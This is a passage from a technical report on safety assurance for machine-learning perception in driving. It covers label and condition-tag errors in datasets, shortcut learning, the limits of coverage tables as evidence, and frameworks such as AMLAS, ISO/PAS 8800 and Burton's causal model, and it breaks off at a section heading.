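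Three-dimensional labels can also be wrong because lidar, the laser scanner that cars often use to measure distance, records different parts of a scene at slightly different times. A car travelling at 90 km/h moves 2.5 metres in a tenth of a second, so an annotator who treats the scan as a snapshot can put the car's box in the wrong place. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined two public datasets, Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes, and one private dataset. It found boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place, with the largest errors on fast-moving objects. This worst-case error is more than twice the 1.2 metres that the road-sign use case allows for a sign's position. The errors are systematic, so more annotators using the same procedure would repeat them.

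An older audit found obvious omissions in professionally labelled data. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, searched the validation set of a public driving dataset from Lyft, which a leading commercial vendor had labelled. They found errors in 32 of 46 scenes. This is not an error rate for labels, because each scene contains many objects and was counted if it had even one error. The researchers found too many errors to list them all. Some of the unmarked vehicles were moving and within 20 metres of the recording car.

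### Missing condition tags

All these studies measured errors in object labels. A coverage table also depends on tags for conditions such as rain, glare and obscuration, and none of the studies measured how often those tags are wrong.

The best evidence on tags comes from interviews. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe, including a carmaker, its suppliers and annotation firms. They grouped the problems the experts described into 18 types, including attribute omission, in which annotators leave out details such as an object's colour, state or degree of occlusion. The experts blamed omissions on unclear requirements, tired annotators and a lack of checks, and said that omissions make systems less reliable in unusual situations.

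The interviews show that this happens in industry but not how often. Attribute omission was one of the less frequently mentioned completeness problems, behind a lack of feedback to annotators and the overrepresentation of common conditions. Many of the 18 types are weaknesses in the process rather than errors in a label. One expert objected to 140-page guidelines, and another described a set of classes from the United States that had no class for trams. Details were lost as requirements passed from carmaker to supplier to annotator, and annotators often didn't know what the data were for.

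Even a low rate of tagging errors could matter. As an invented example, suppose that annotators of the road-sign dataset record each of the six attributes correctly 98% of the time, with independent mistakes. Only 0.98⁶, or 89%, of the images would then be in the right cell. The errors would distort rare conditions most. If 520 of the 52,000 images really show high rain, and annotators wrongly give that tag to 1% of the others, they add 515 false cases. About half of the images tagged "high rain" would then show something else. Omitted tags remove real cases from rare conditions, so an image of a foggy road with no fog tag may end up in the cell for clear weather.

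### What public datasets reveal about private ones

Developers rarely publish error rates for the data behind their safety cases, and rates from public datasets are a poor substitute. KITTI, for example, dates from 2012 and was designed for comparing algorithms. A carmaker may pay for more careful annotation, write stricter labelling rules or audit the results, but it may also have far more data and less time to check each image. One interviewed expert said that reviewing all the data by hand was not economically viable.

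The few available examples from private datasets show the same kinds of error. Kang and colleagues, some of whom worked at the Toyota Research Institute, carefully checked a 15-second scene from an internal dataset labelled by a commercial vendor. They found 24 objects with no label at any point in the scene. Elsewhere in that dataset, both the vendor and the institute's first audit missed a motorcycle that was close to the car but visible for less than a second between other vehicles. These individual cases cannot establish an error rate for the whole dataset.

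Developers can still use public data to decide where to look for label errors. Many of the missing labels are for small, crowded or partly hidden objects. Applying different rules to the same images can change the error rate more than fiftyfold, so a developer has to measure its own rate, using a definition of error based on its safety requirements.

The way the developer draws the sample also matters. In the road-sign use case, the team checked a random sample of the boxes its annotators had drawn. If 299 randomly chosen boxes are all correct, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the boxes are wrong. But a stop sign that everyone overlooked has no box, so it cannot appear in that sample. To find it, someone has to search whole images, preferably without seeing the existing labels first.

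## What do wrong labels do to training and to measured safety?

Developers use labels to train a model and then to score it. Errors in the test labels distort the figures in the safety case even when the model has learned the right rule.

Suppose a detector misses 100 of the 10,000 labelled pedestrians in a test set, for a measured miss rate of 1%. Suppose also that 11.1% of the visible pedestrians have no label. This figure is only illustrative; it comes from Penquitt and colleagues' count for Cityscapes, which covers all classes, not just pedestrians. The test set would then show about 11,249 pedestrians, and the measured miss rate would exclude the 1,249 without labels.

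| Share of unlabelled pedestrians that the detector misses | Pedestrians missed in all | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.9% |
| 1%, as for labelled ones | 112 | 1.0% |
| Half | 724 | 6.4% |
| All | 1,349 | 12.0% |

In general, the true miss rate is (1 − u)m + uk, where m is the measured miss rate, u is the share of pedestrians without a label and k is the miss rate among those. The developer can measure m and can estimate u by searching a sample of images for unlabelled pedestrians, but can estimate k only by running the detector on those pedestrians. If the requirement allowed a miss rate of 5%, the detector could miss at most 37% of the unlabelled pedestrians.

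The number of false alarms can narrow the range without any new labels. When the detector draws a box around an unlabelled pedestrian, the scoring software counts the box as a false alarm. If the detector produced 200 false alarms in the test, it found at most 200 of the 1,249 unlabelled pedestrians, and its true miss rate is at least 10.2%.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new test with an imperfect older one. In *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, Obradović (2022) examined a rapid COVID-19 test that missed 8.3% of PCR-positive cases in interim results and 15.4% in final ones. But PCR also misses infections. Assuming that PCR detects 90% of infections and gives no false positives, Obradović put the rapid test's true miss rate between 20% and 23.9%. The upper figure comes from the formula above: 0.9 × 15.4% + 10% = 23.9%.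 The lower figure is high because the rapid test was positive for few people with a negative PCR result, so it can have caught few of the infections that PCR missed. Similarly, a low number of false alarms limits how many unlabelled pedestrians a detector can have found.

### Targets below the label error rate

A similar bound applies to a classifier, which gives one answer per image. Let e be the share of images on which it disagrees with the label, h the share of labels that are wrong, and t the share of images on which the classifier is really wrong. The classifier can be wrong only if it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong, so t is at most e + h. A label can be wrong only if the classifier disagrees with it or is wrong too, so h is at most e + t. And the classifier can disagree with the label only if one of them is wrong, so e is at most t + h. Together, these give

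|e − h| ≤ t ≤ e + h.

Northcutt and colleagues found that an average of 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten test sets. If h is 3.3%, a perfect classifier would disagree with every wrong label and have a measured error of 3.3%. But a classifier with that measured error could have a true error anywhere from 0 to 6.6%. A classifier that matched every label would have a measured error of zero and a true error of 3.3%.

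If the target is a true error of at most 1%, no measured error could confirm that the classifier meets it, because e + h is never less than 3.3%. A measured error of 1% would mean that the true error was at least 2.3%, so a classifier that appeared to pass would have failed. To confirm the target, the developer needs better labels, or evidence about how the model's errors relate to the label errors. More test images with equally unreliable labels would not help.

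Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found real failures hidden by label noise. They examined 15 language-model benchmarks on which scores had levelled off, often at 90% to 95%, and people tended to blame bad questions for the remaining errors. They gave a sample of questions to several models, inspected every question that any model appeared to get wrong, and corrected or removed the faulty ones. Label noise accounted for more than half of the apparent failures on most of the benchmarks. But on most of the cleaned sets, no model available in January 2025 answered every question correctly.

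### When the annotator and the model make the same mistake

If annotators overlooked pedestrians at random, a detector that missed 1% of the labelled pedestrians would also miss about 1% of the unlabelled ones, so its measured miss rate would be right. In a two-class test, random label errors make a good classifier look worse than it is. If 3.3% of the labels were flipped at random, a classifier with a true error rate of 1% would have a measured error rate of about 4.2%, and a developer who knew the flip rate could calculate the true rate from the measured one.

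Real label errors tend to fall on images that are also hard for models. In COCO, Penquitt and colleagues counted 16,219 missing boxes under their broad definition, but only 2,685 after excluding objects less than 40 pixels tall and those on which fewer than 80% of voters agreed. Detectors also do worse on small objects. Grounding DINO, the best detector on COCO, scored 38.4 out of 100 on small objects and 78.8 on large ones, on a measure that compares its predictions with the annotators' votes.

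ImageNet shows the same pattern. Volkov and colleagues tested ten models on images with a single valid class. The models were right 77% to 97% of the time when the original label was correct, but only 36% to 46% of the time when it was wrong.

Obradović describes a "tendency to wrongly agree", where the test under study is more likely than not to make the same mistake as the reference when the reference is wrong. If a swab picks up no virus, both PCR and a rapid test can miss the infection. Likewise, both the annotator and the detector may miss a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk. If the detector misses at least half of the unlabelled pedestrians, the true miss rate in the example is at least 6.4%.

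Labels made by models may strengthen this tendency. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes large annotation projects that use automatic labelling, where the models make unpredictable errors that people are slow to review. A labelling model and a detector trained on similar data could easily miss the same pedestrians, and the detector would then score well on the images where both had failed.

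### When the condition tags are wrong

Wrong condition tags can make an empty cell look covered. Suppose a dataset has no images of half-hidden signs on foggy nights, but has 500 of half-hidden signs on clear nights. If annotators wrongly tag 1% of those 500 as foggy, the table will show five images in a cell that should be empty.

Tagging errors can also hide poor performance in a condition. In the invented example, 520 images are correctly tagged as high rain and 515 are wrongly tagged as high rain. If a detector finds the sign in 60% of the correctly tagged images and 95% of the wrongly tagged ones, its measured success rate for "high rain" is 77%.

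Wrong tags also weaken methods that use tags to correct a shortcut. In Waterbirds, if 5% of the background tags were wrong, the group tagged "waterbird on land" would contain about 53 waterbirds actually on land and 53 on water. About half the birds in the group tagged "landbird on water" would also have the wrong background tag. A developer who gave the four tagged groups equal weight would expect the background to match the bird half the time, but it would still match about 75% of the time. In the linear model introduced earlier, the background would contribute ln 3, or 1.10, instead of zero.

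*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) reports experiments in which two standard ways of balancing groups lost accuracy at similar rates as the group tags became less reliable. With only 5% of the tags wrong, a method that ignored them could outperform methods that used them.

### Scores on corrected labels

All ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested scored higher on ImageNet's corrected labels. GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, and two other general-purpose models that handle both text and images gained between 5 and 6 points. Specialised image classifiers gained at most 1.2 points, and the best of them, EVA-02, rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%. Part of the increase came from more generous scoring, since models now got credit for naming any valid class in the image.

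The gains were uneven enough to change some rankings. EfficientNetV2 fell from third to fifth, behind two models trained to match images with text. On images with one valid class but a wrong original label, EVA-02 had the lowest accuracy of the ten models (35.6%) and GPT-5.4 had the highest (46.1%). One likely reason is that the specialised classifiers had learned ImageNet's labelling patterns, including its errors.

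Object detectors changed more. The table gives the mean average precision (0 to 100) that Penquitt and colleagues measured, first with the original labels and then with the corrected ones.

| Detector | KITTI | Cityscapes | COCO | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 → 39.4 | 34.2 → 43.8 | 56.9 → 52.1 | 80.0 → 73.8 |
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 → 27.3 | 38.2 → 42.5 | 52.4 → 47.2 | 70.3 → 64.2 |
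| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 → 26.7 | 38.1 → 44.4 | 51.7 → 47.8 | 74.4 → 67.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 → 26.7 | 35.9 → 41.0 | 47.1 → 43.1 | 61.2 → 55.6 |
| YOLOv8-World v2 | 19.9 → 24.4 | 24.1 → 30.4 | 44.5 → 43.8 | 69.6 → 65.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 9.3 → 9.6 | 11.6 → 13.8 | 28.7 → 28.6 | 52.8 → 49.2 |

The researchers describe the rankings as largely stable. On COCO and Pascal VOC, only models with adjacent ranks changed places. The rankings were less stable on the street-scene datasets, where Grounding DINO moved from fourth to second on Cityscapes and from fourth to first on KITTI.

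The detectors trained on KITTI scored far lower under the new labels, which include objects in KITTI's "don't care" regions. These detectors had probably learned to ignore those objects, so the drop does not mean that they became unsafe. Grounding DINO finds objects from written class names, and the new labels count as correct some of its detections that the old labels counted as false alarms. A stable ranking only helps a developer choose between detectors. A requirement such as Hawkins's minimum score of 0.90 depends on the absolute score, which changed by more than 50 points for one detector on KITTI.

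### Random errors in the training labels

In training, the effect of a wrong label depends on why it is wrong. Suppose an image has an 80% chance of showing a stop sign, and annotators flip 10% of labels at random. The chance that it is labeled "stop sign" falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, but "stop sign" is still the best answer. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) gives general conditions under which label errors leave the best decision rule unchanged. A suitable model with unlimited data could therefore learn the right rule despite the flips.

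With limited data, random label flips can push a model towards a shortcut. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) shows this for linear models large enough to memorise their training data. Suppose there are 10,000 images, and the core always gives the true label while the cue gives it 95% of the time. Without flips, a model that uses only the core has nothing to memorise, while one that uses only the cue must memorise 500 exceptions. If 10% of labels are flipped, the core model must memorise 1,000 images and the cue model 1,400, so the gap between them shrinks from 500 to 400.

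The core's advantage has shrunk from 500 images to 400. In general, the advantage is n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η), where n is the number of images, γ is the cue's accuracy and η is the share of flipped labels. Training favours small weights, so if the core is harder to use than the cue and needs larger weights, a smaller advantage may no longer be enough to offset them. More data increases n, which restores some of the advantage, and in Qiao and Low's simulations more data reduced the errors.

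Qiao and Low also flipped 10% of the labels at random in real image datasets and tried five training methods on pretrained networks. Worst-group accuracy fell from 85–88% to 57–62% on Waterbirds and from 87–89% to 59–63% on the blond-hair task. The experiment does not show how much of these large losses came from greater reliance on the cue and how much from generally poorer learning. Qiao and Low suspect that pretraining and data augmentation make the problem they describe in theory less severe in practice.

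### Labels that follow the cue

A random label flip makes the core and the cue look equally unreliable. A label error is worse if the label contradicts the core but still matches the cue. Alavi analyses a case where this happens, in which a developer edits training images to weaken a shortcut, for instance by replacing their backgrounds. An automatic validator is meant to reject edits that change the correct label. A false accept is an edit that changed the core but was accepted anyway. For example, an image generator might turn a stop sign into a different sign but leave the white line in place, while the label still reads "stop sign".

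Let p be the probability that the core points to the correct label before any false accepts. If a share δ of the training images are false accepts, the core agrees with the label in only p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ of them. The cues that the developer has not neutralised are as reliable as before. In the linear model, every group with an intact core is classified correctly as long as δ is below

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1).

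R is the sum of the remaining cues' log-odds, and σ(R) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴿ) converts that sum into a probability. In the table, the core is right 95% of the time and each cue is right 80% of the time.

| Cues not neutralised | Combined odds | σ(R) | Tolerable share of false accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| One | 4 to 1 | 80% | 17% |
| Two | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | 1% |
| Three | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | None |

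With one cue, 17% false accepts lower the core's agreement with the label to 80%, the same as the cue's. With a second cue, no stronger than the first, the model can tolerate almost no false accepts, and with three it fails even when there are none.

Unequal classes reduce the tolerance in the same way. If only 20% of the images show stop signs, the odds are 4 to 1 against a stop sign before the model processes the image. For stop signs, this has the same effect as another misleading 80% cue, so a single remaining cue would lower the tolerance to 1%.

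Alavi added this correction after a prediction failed. In the test with birds on land and water, with the background neutralised and the watermark still active, the original formula gave a tolerance of 10%. But false accepts in 5% of the images reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Correcting for waterbirds' 21% share of the images lowered the tolerance to 3%, which fitted the results.

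Deep networks do not always have such a sharp limit. On the cat and dog pictures, with all four cues neutralised, worst-group accuracy fell gradually, from 73.3% with no false accepts to 54.7% with 30% false accepts.

### When a single false accept is enough

A cleaner dataset can be more fragile. Suppose the core and one remaining cue both match the label in every training image. As before, the core has weight u, the cue has size B and weight v, and long training finds the smallest weights that satisfy every example. The ordinary images require u + Bv ≥ 1. One false accept, where the core is wrong and the cue is right, adds the condition −u + Bv ≥ 1. Adding the two conditions gives Bv ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is u = 0 and v = 1/B, which means the model now ignores the core completely.

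In Alavi's simulation, one false accept among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps, as soon as the model fitted that example. A penalty on large weights prevented this, because fitting a single odd example would increase the penalty more than it reduced the loss on that example. The model can therefore leave the example misclassified and keep using the core feature.

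Adding one correctly labelled counterexample, in which the core is right and the cue is misleading, requires u − Bv ≥ 1, which contradicts the condition from the false accept. No weights on these two features can satisfy both conditions, so training settles on weights for which the core's contribution exceeds the cue's by ln(a/b), where a is the number of correctly labelled counterexamples and b the number of false accepts. With one of each, the two contributions are equal and cancel out when the features disagree. With three counterexamples to one false accept, the model would follow the core.

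### From edited images to annotators' mistakes

Alavi's theorem is about edited images that a validator wrongly accepts, not about annotators' mistakes. Its calculation applies to an annotation error only if, as with those images, the label contradicts the core and the cues keep their usual link with the label. It does not cover random label flips or objects that nobody marked.

Annotators can make errors of this form when they rely on context. Volkov and colleagues found objects a few dozen pixels across that people could recognise only from their surroundings. Similarly, someone labelling a distant, blurred sign might decide it is a stop sign because of the white line in front of it.

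Such errors can do more harm than the theorem predicts, because it assumes that false accepts are equally common whether the cue is right or wrong. An annotator who goes by the white line makes mistakes only where the line misleads, so each mistake lowers the core's agreement with the labels and raises the line's. With a core at 95% and one cue at 80%, the two match the labels equally often when 7.5% of the labels are wrong, rather than 17%, because 0.95 − 0.075 and 0.80 + 0.075 both equal 0.875.

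Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulate this kind of annotation error more closely in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. They flipped labels only in the rare groups of Waterbirds, so that a waterbird on land was labelled "landbird" and the wrong label matched the background. They tested an existing method that corrects suspicious labels by comparing each image with similar ones. The method's worst-group accuracy was 88.1% when 10% of the labels in the rare groups were wrong, and 7.5% when 60% were wrong.

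The rare groups contain only 240 images, so 60% of their labels is about 144, or 3% of the training set. The same method still reached 68.9% when 30% of all labels were flipped at random. These random errors were ten times as numerous but did far less damage, probably because most of an image's neighbours still had correct labels.

Jo and colleagues' own method held up much better, scoring 78.3% at the highest error rate in the rare groups. It gives more weight to training images that resemble a small validation set with correct labels and group tags. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) likewise reports only a slight loss of worst-group accuracy when the group-labelled set is clean and up to 40% of the other labels are corrupted. Both methods require knowing which groups are rare and having carefully checked examples from them.

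## What do these findings show about inferring safe behaviour from coverage?

When a developer offers data coverage as evidence of safety, the argument behind it usually has five steps:

1. Every listed cell contains enough examples.
2. The labels and condition tags on those examples are right.
3. Training on them yields a rule based on features that hold in use.
4. The developer has measured the model's performance in each cell correctly.
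5. The model therefore behaves acceptably across the whole domain.

A developer can check the cell counts and the labels by looking at the data, but nobody can tell which rule a trained network uses just by looking at it. Developers therefore normally infer the third step from the first two, and good test scores are supposed to confirm it.

Shortcuts give a reason to doubt that inference. A reviewer can accept that every cell is full and every label correct, and still doubt that the detector learned the shape of a stop sign rather than the white line beside it. The three networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained on identical Waterbirds images differed widely in worst-group accuracy, so full cells do not determine which rule a model learns. This kind of doubt is an undercutting defeater. It does not show that the conclusion is false, because the detector may still have learned the right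 rule.

Label errors mainly undermine the evidence for safe behaviour. A wrong tag can cause an empty cell to be counted as covered, and if a pedestrian has no labelled box, the test score can omit the system's failure to detect them. An observed failure in a covered cell, whatever its cause, rebuts the claim that the system behaves acceptably in those conditions.

| Finding | Where the argument breaks | Kind of defeater |
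|---|---|---|
| The model relies on a cue in the training data | Between good data and a sound rule (step 3) | Undercutting |
| The test images contain the same cue | Between good scores and safe behaviour (step 5) | Undercutting |
| Condition tags are wrong | Cell counts and scores per cell (steps 1, 2 and 4) | Undermining |
| Classes are wrong or objects unmarked | Labels and test scores (steps 2 and 4) | Undermining |
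| Wrong labels follow the cue | Labels, and also the rule that the model learns (steps 2 and 3) | Undermining and undercutting |
| The model fails in a covered cell | The conclusion (step 5) | Rebutting |

Whether a finding rebuts a claim or only undermines the evidence for it depends on the claim. An audit that finds 12% of labels wrong rebuts the claim that the labels are right, and undermines the evidence that the model is safe. The cancer detector was wrong nine times out of ten in its worst group, which rebuts any claim that it was reliable. For other detectors, that failure is only a reason to distrust the inference from coverage to safe behaviour. It is hard to say how strong that reason is, because researchers built many of these datasets to produce shortcuts, and their results don't show how often shortcuts occur in commercial systems.

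Reaching 95% confidence in the conclusion would require about 98.7% confidence in each of the first four steps, by the rule that Barrett and colleagues use for independent components. The steps are not really independent, because one bad audit of the labels can weaken several of them at once.

### The reply from AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800

A safety engineer could fairly object that no competent safety case infers safe behaviour from coverage alone. In AMLAS, the claim about data requirements is only that they make it "possible to develop" a model that meets its safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues also ask for a separate argument about training that justifies the type of model, its parameters and the development process. Another argument, about verification, must show that the test data are sufficient to verify the intent of each safety requirement, not just its wording.

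ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the problem even more directly. According to Hawkins's list of its requirements, verification must provide evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". Reporting a stop sign because of a white line is surely unintended functionality. Safety engineers can already record such doubts as argument defeaters. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, provide generic templates for these defeaters alongside their templates for systems that use machine learning.

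The reply rebuts the claim that these methods treat coverage as proof of safety. It doesn't show that developers who follow the methods will find a shortcut. Whether they do depends on the evidence in the training and verification arguments.

In the road-sign use case, the evidence about training is mostly a development log. The team chose YOLO, a widely used detector, started from a network that had been used in an autonomous truck, trained many candidates and picked one with a good balance between missed signs and false detections. These decisions are reasonable, but none of them shows which features the model uses. The coverage table also leaves out the images that trained the truck's network, so the detector could have inherited a shortcut from them. Choosing among candidates by test score would not remove such a shortcut, since D'Amour and colleagues found that models with nearly equal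 scores can behave quite differently on unusual images.

For verification, ISO/PAS 8800 calls for established methods of deriving test cases, including boundary values, equivalence classes and error guessing. An equivalence class is a set of inputs that the tester expects the software to treat alike, so a few can stand for the rest. In ordinary software, a tester can often check that expectation against the code. A developer who samples a few images from each coverage cell is treating the cell as an equivalence class, but a detector that relies on the white line treats signs with the line differently from signs without it in every cell. Error guessing could expose this difference if a tester suspects that the line matters.

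Formal verification, which gives a mathematical proof about a model, has a similar gap. The use case applies DeepCert to check how much haze an image can contain before the detector fails. The guarantee applies to the images in the verification set and hazier versions of them. If those images all contain a white line, so do the hazier versions, and a detector that relies on the line could pass.

### When the verification data share the cue

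When outsiders assemble the verification data, developers can't tune the model to the test, but the test images can still contain the same correlations as the training images. If nearly all stop signs stand beside a white line, nearly all the stop signs that an honest and independent team photographs will too.

The testers in the use case also made some of their difficult images by altering existing ones. Adding fog to a photograph of a stop sign doesn't change the road markings. A thousand such images may therefore cover many new combinations of fog, darkness and obscuration without including a stop sign that has no line on the road beside it.

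A detector can pass verification even when the verification set contains the exceptions. Suppose the line is missing at 2% of stop signs, and the detector finds every sign with a line but none without one. It finds the sign in 98% of frames, which exceeds the required 95%. Among 1,000 stop signs in the verification data, the detector would miss all of the 20 or so without a line, but nobody would have a reason to look at them because the overall score is above the requirement.

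Whether detecting signs in 98% of frames is good enough depends on how the misses are distributed. Say the camera films each sign in 20 frames, and the car stops if the detector finds the sign in at least ten. If the detector missed 5% of frames independently, the car would fail to stop at about one sign in two billion. This figure is idealised, because a branch that hides a sign in one frame usually hides it in the next. The shortcut detector misses only 2% of frames, but when it misses a sign, it misses it in every frame, so the car would drive through one stop sign in 50.

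*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) therefore treats the distribution of errors as a separate property to evaluate. Later processing can filter out scattered errors more easily than consecutive ones. Burton suggests that safety requirements could limit the number of successive errors or require errors to be spread evenly across types of input. The detector in this example would fail a limit on successive misses, provided that the test included signs without lines.

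### Testing every cell separately

A developer could try to answer the objection by testing each cell thoroughly instead of relying on an average. As with the random sample of 299 boxes, 300 independent tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate in a cell is below about 1%. For the stop sign's 1,728 cells, this would take 518,400 tests, ten times the number of images in the whole road-sign dataset.

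The tests must also be independent. Three hundred frames of one sign, filmed as a car approaches it once, are closer to one test than to 300, so the developer would need about half a million separate encounters with stop signs.

Even then, the 95% confidence applies to each cell separately. If the true failure rate were 1% in every cell, about 85 of the 1,728 cells would show no failures in 300 tests by luck. To be 95% confident that every cell was below 1%, a cautious developer would need 1,040 tests without a failure in each, or about 1.8 million in total. A detector with a true failure rate of 0.5% would rarely pass 1,040 tests in a cell without a failure, and would pass even 300 in only 22% of cells. The developer would then have to allow some failures and run more tests.

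The white line remains a problem at any of these sample sizes. If every image in a cell contains the line, the detector will pass whether there are 300 tests or 300,000, and the results will provide no information about signs without it. If the line is missing from 0.1% of the cell's images, 300 tests have only a 26% chance of including at least one of them. The 1% bound is valid for images with the same mixture of lined and unlined signs as the test. If road works removed the lines at a tenth of junctions, the failure rate across all junctions would be 10%, even though the original test's statistics were correct.

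The developer could add the line as a seventh attribute, present or absent, but this would double the number of cells and raise the total to 1,036,800 tests. Each further yes-or-no cue would double the total again. With ten such cues, 300 tests per cell would come to about 531 million tests. Testing every combination therefore cannot replace working out which cues the model is likely to use.

### How Burton connects data to failures

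Burton's causal model describes how a weakness in the data can lead to an accident. A cause, such as a spurious correlation in the training data, produces an insufficiency in the model. Certain inputs, which Burton calls triggering conditions, expose the insufficiency and produce an error. The error becomes a safety-related failure if the rest of the system does not catch it. In the road-sign example, the correlation between lines and stop signs is the cause, the model's reliance on the line is the insufficiency, a freshly resurfaced junction is the triggering condition and the missed sign is the error.

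Burton divides evidence into four categories. The developer can measure the failure rate directly, evaluate particular insufficiencies in the model, show that checks during operation catch errors, or show that design choices such as criteria for training data make insufficiencies less likely. Coverage of the training data belongs to the last category. Burton requires the developer to validate design measures with evidence from the first two categories, so a complete coverage table is weak evidence until someone shows how the coverage affected the model.

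The failure rate is also hard to measure. Burton considers a system acceptably safe if it meets its requirements on a large enough share of inputs, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in use. Nobody knows those weights exactly for a public road, and a simple test score weights every test image equally. Because machine learning failures tend to cluster around particular conditions, sampling with the wrong weights can give a poor estimate of the failure rate. Burton calls the step from the collected evidence to the real failure rate a "leap of faith", which the developer should make as small as possible.

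The table in his example analysis of a pedestrian detector gives coverage of the operating domain as the metric for poor generalisation caused by an incomplete specification. For spurious correlations, the metric is "conceptual disentanglement", roughly how well the model keeps separate concepts apart internally. Using separate metrics fits the experimental results better than a single measure of data quality would. The table, which is only an excerpt, links spurious correlations to false detections, but they can just as easily cause missed ones, as at the resurfaced junction.

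*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) develops this approach into a fuller argument. It makes separate claims that the datasets are a suitable selection from the input space, which includes coverage, and that their labels and other metadata are accurate. It makes further claims about the model's design and measured performance. The paper notes that synthetic data can reduce the risk of labelling errors, because the software that generates each image also records what is in it, but can increase the risk that the data do not match the real environment. Switching to synthetic images may therefore answer an undermining defeater but create an undercutting one.

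The paper also distinguishes a reviewer's doubts about an argument's context, evidence and inferences. Doubts about evidence and inferences correspond closely to undermining and undercutting defeaters. Doubts about context add a problem that comes before all five steps. The list of cells may itself be wrong, as when the road-sign table leaves out snow.

The paper calls the difference between the estimated and actual failure rates the assurance gap. Some of this gap is statistical uncertainty, which more tests reduce. The rest comes from doubt about whether the evidence is complete and whether the developer understands what causes the failures. The paper finds the gap particularly sensitive to these doubts. Increasing the number of tests per cell from 300 to 1,040 reduces the statistical uncertainty, but does not show whether the test images lack some condition that matters.

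### The landscape method

Another approach starts from known weaknesses of AI and requires evidence that each has been addressed. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) begins with a list of concerns, such as inaccurate labels, problems with synthetic data and lack of robustness. A team of safety, AI and subject experts removes those that do not apply and breaks each remaining concern into specific goals. The team writes pass-or-fail requirements for each goal, then takes measurements and makes corrections until the system meets them.

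Their example is a driverless regional train whose model marks which pixels in a camera image belong to the track. For inaccurate labels, they set three goals: a sound labelling process, a check of the labels and their effect on the model, and automatic detection of suspicious labels. Annotators must pass a test on the labelling guidelines, which should settle questions such as whether "track" means only the metal rails. To measure the effect of errors, the developer trains one copy of the model on accurate labels and another on deliberately corrupted ones, then compares them on a test set with accurate labels.

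These requirements address label errors more directly than a general claim that the data are accurate, but some are weaker than they look. One is that a human inspector must review more than a chosen percentage of the labels, and a report that the review took place is enough to meet it. It sets no limit on how many errors may remain in the unreviewed labels. The comparison between the two copies uses an average score, which can hide the kind of damage that Jo and colleagues found when the wrong labels fell in rare groups. Schnitzer and colleagues also suggest the labelling procedures of ImageNet and COCO as possible models that developers can refine into guidelines for their own application. The later audits of both datasets are a reason to copy those procedures with care.

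The method is better suited to catching shortcuts when it deals with synthetic data. Besides checking that accuracy is similar on real and synthetic images, the developer must compare the network's internal activity on the two kinds of image, and treat the synthetic images as questionable if the patterns differ too much. For the rainy stop signs, this comparison might show that the detector responds to the generator's streaks, even if it scored equally well on both sets.

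To assess robustness, Schnitzer and colleagues list the conditions that the train must handle and test the model under each of them. They acknowledge that it is hard to show that such a list is complete, so they add a search for unknown conditions that make the model fail. Only that search could reveal an unlisted cue, but they do not specify how to conduct it or when to stop. They also say that dealing with every concern does not yield an estimate of the probability of harm. The method can show that a developer looked for known problems and met the thresholds that its experts chose, which is useful evidence but not enough to infer that the model will behave safely.

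### What coverage does support

Checking coverage is most informative when it reveals a gap. If the test data contain no half-hidden signs in fog at night, the developer has no direct measurement of the detector's performance in those conditions, however high its average score. Combinations missing from the training data can also make the model worse, as happened when Roder and Schweighofer removed the rare groups from Waterbirds.

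A developer can act on a gap by collecting more data or by restricting the system. If the model meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developer to tell the engineers responsible for the wider system. Hawkins gives the example of a vehicle that may operate only up to a certain level of fog. The developer would need test images at different levels of fog to set that limit.

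Training data do not always need to cover every combination. The robot that Xing and colleagues trained with a third object usually succeeded on pairings absent from its training data. A model that has learned the core feature can sometimes handle a new combination, which is one reason AMLAS lets developers justify gaps. But the researchers knew the robot could do this only because they tested the missing pairings. Coverage therefore matters more in verification than in training.

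With accurate labels and enough tests in each cell, a developer can support the limited claim that the detector performs well in the listed conditions, on signs and roads like those in the test images. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer may have more confidence in a limited claim than in a broad one. The limited claim still holds after the developer discovers that the detector relies on white lines, because the claim covers only roads where the lines are as common as in the test. To extend the claim to other roads, the developer needs evidence about how the detector behaves without the lines.

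## Can shortcuts be found and removed before deployment?

To show that a detector would still work on roads without white lines, a developer has to vary the input or the requested prediction and see how the output changes. The developer can hide part of the image, compare images that share a cue, edit the cue, or ask for a prediction that the image should not support. Few teams run such tests. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review of work up to 2024, found that most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

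### Hiding the relevant part

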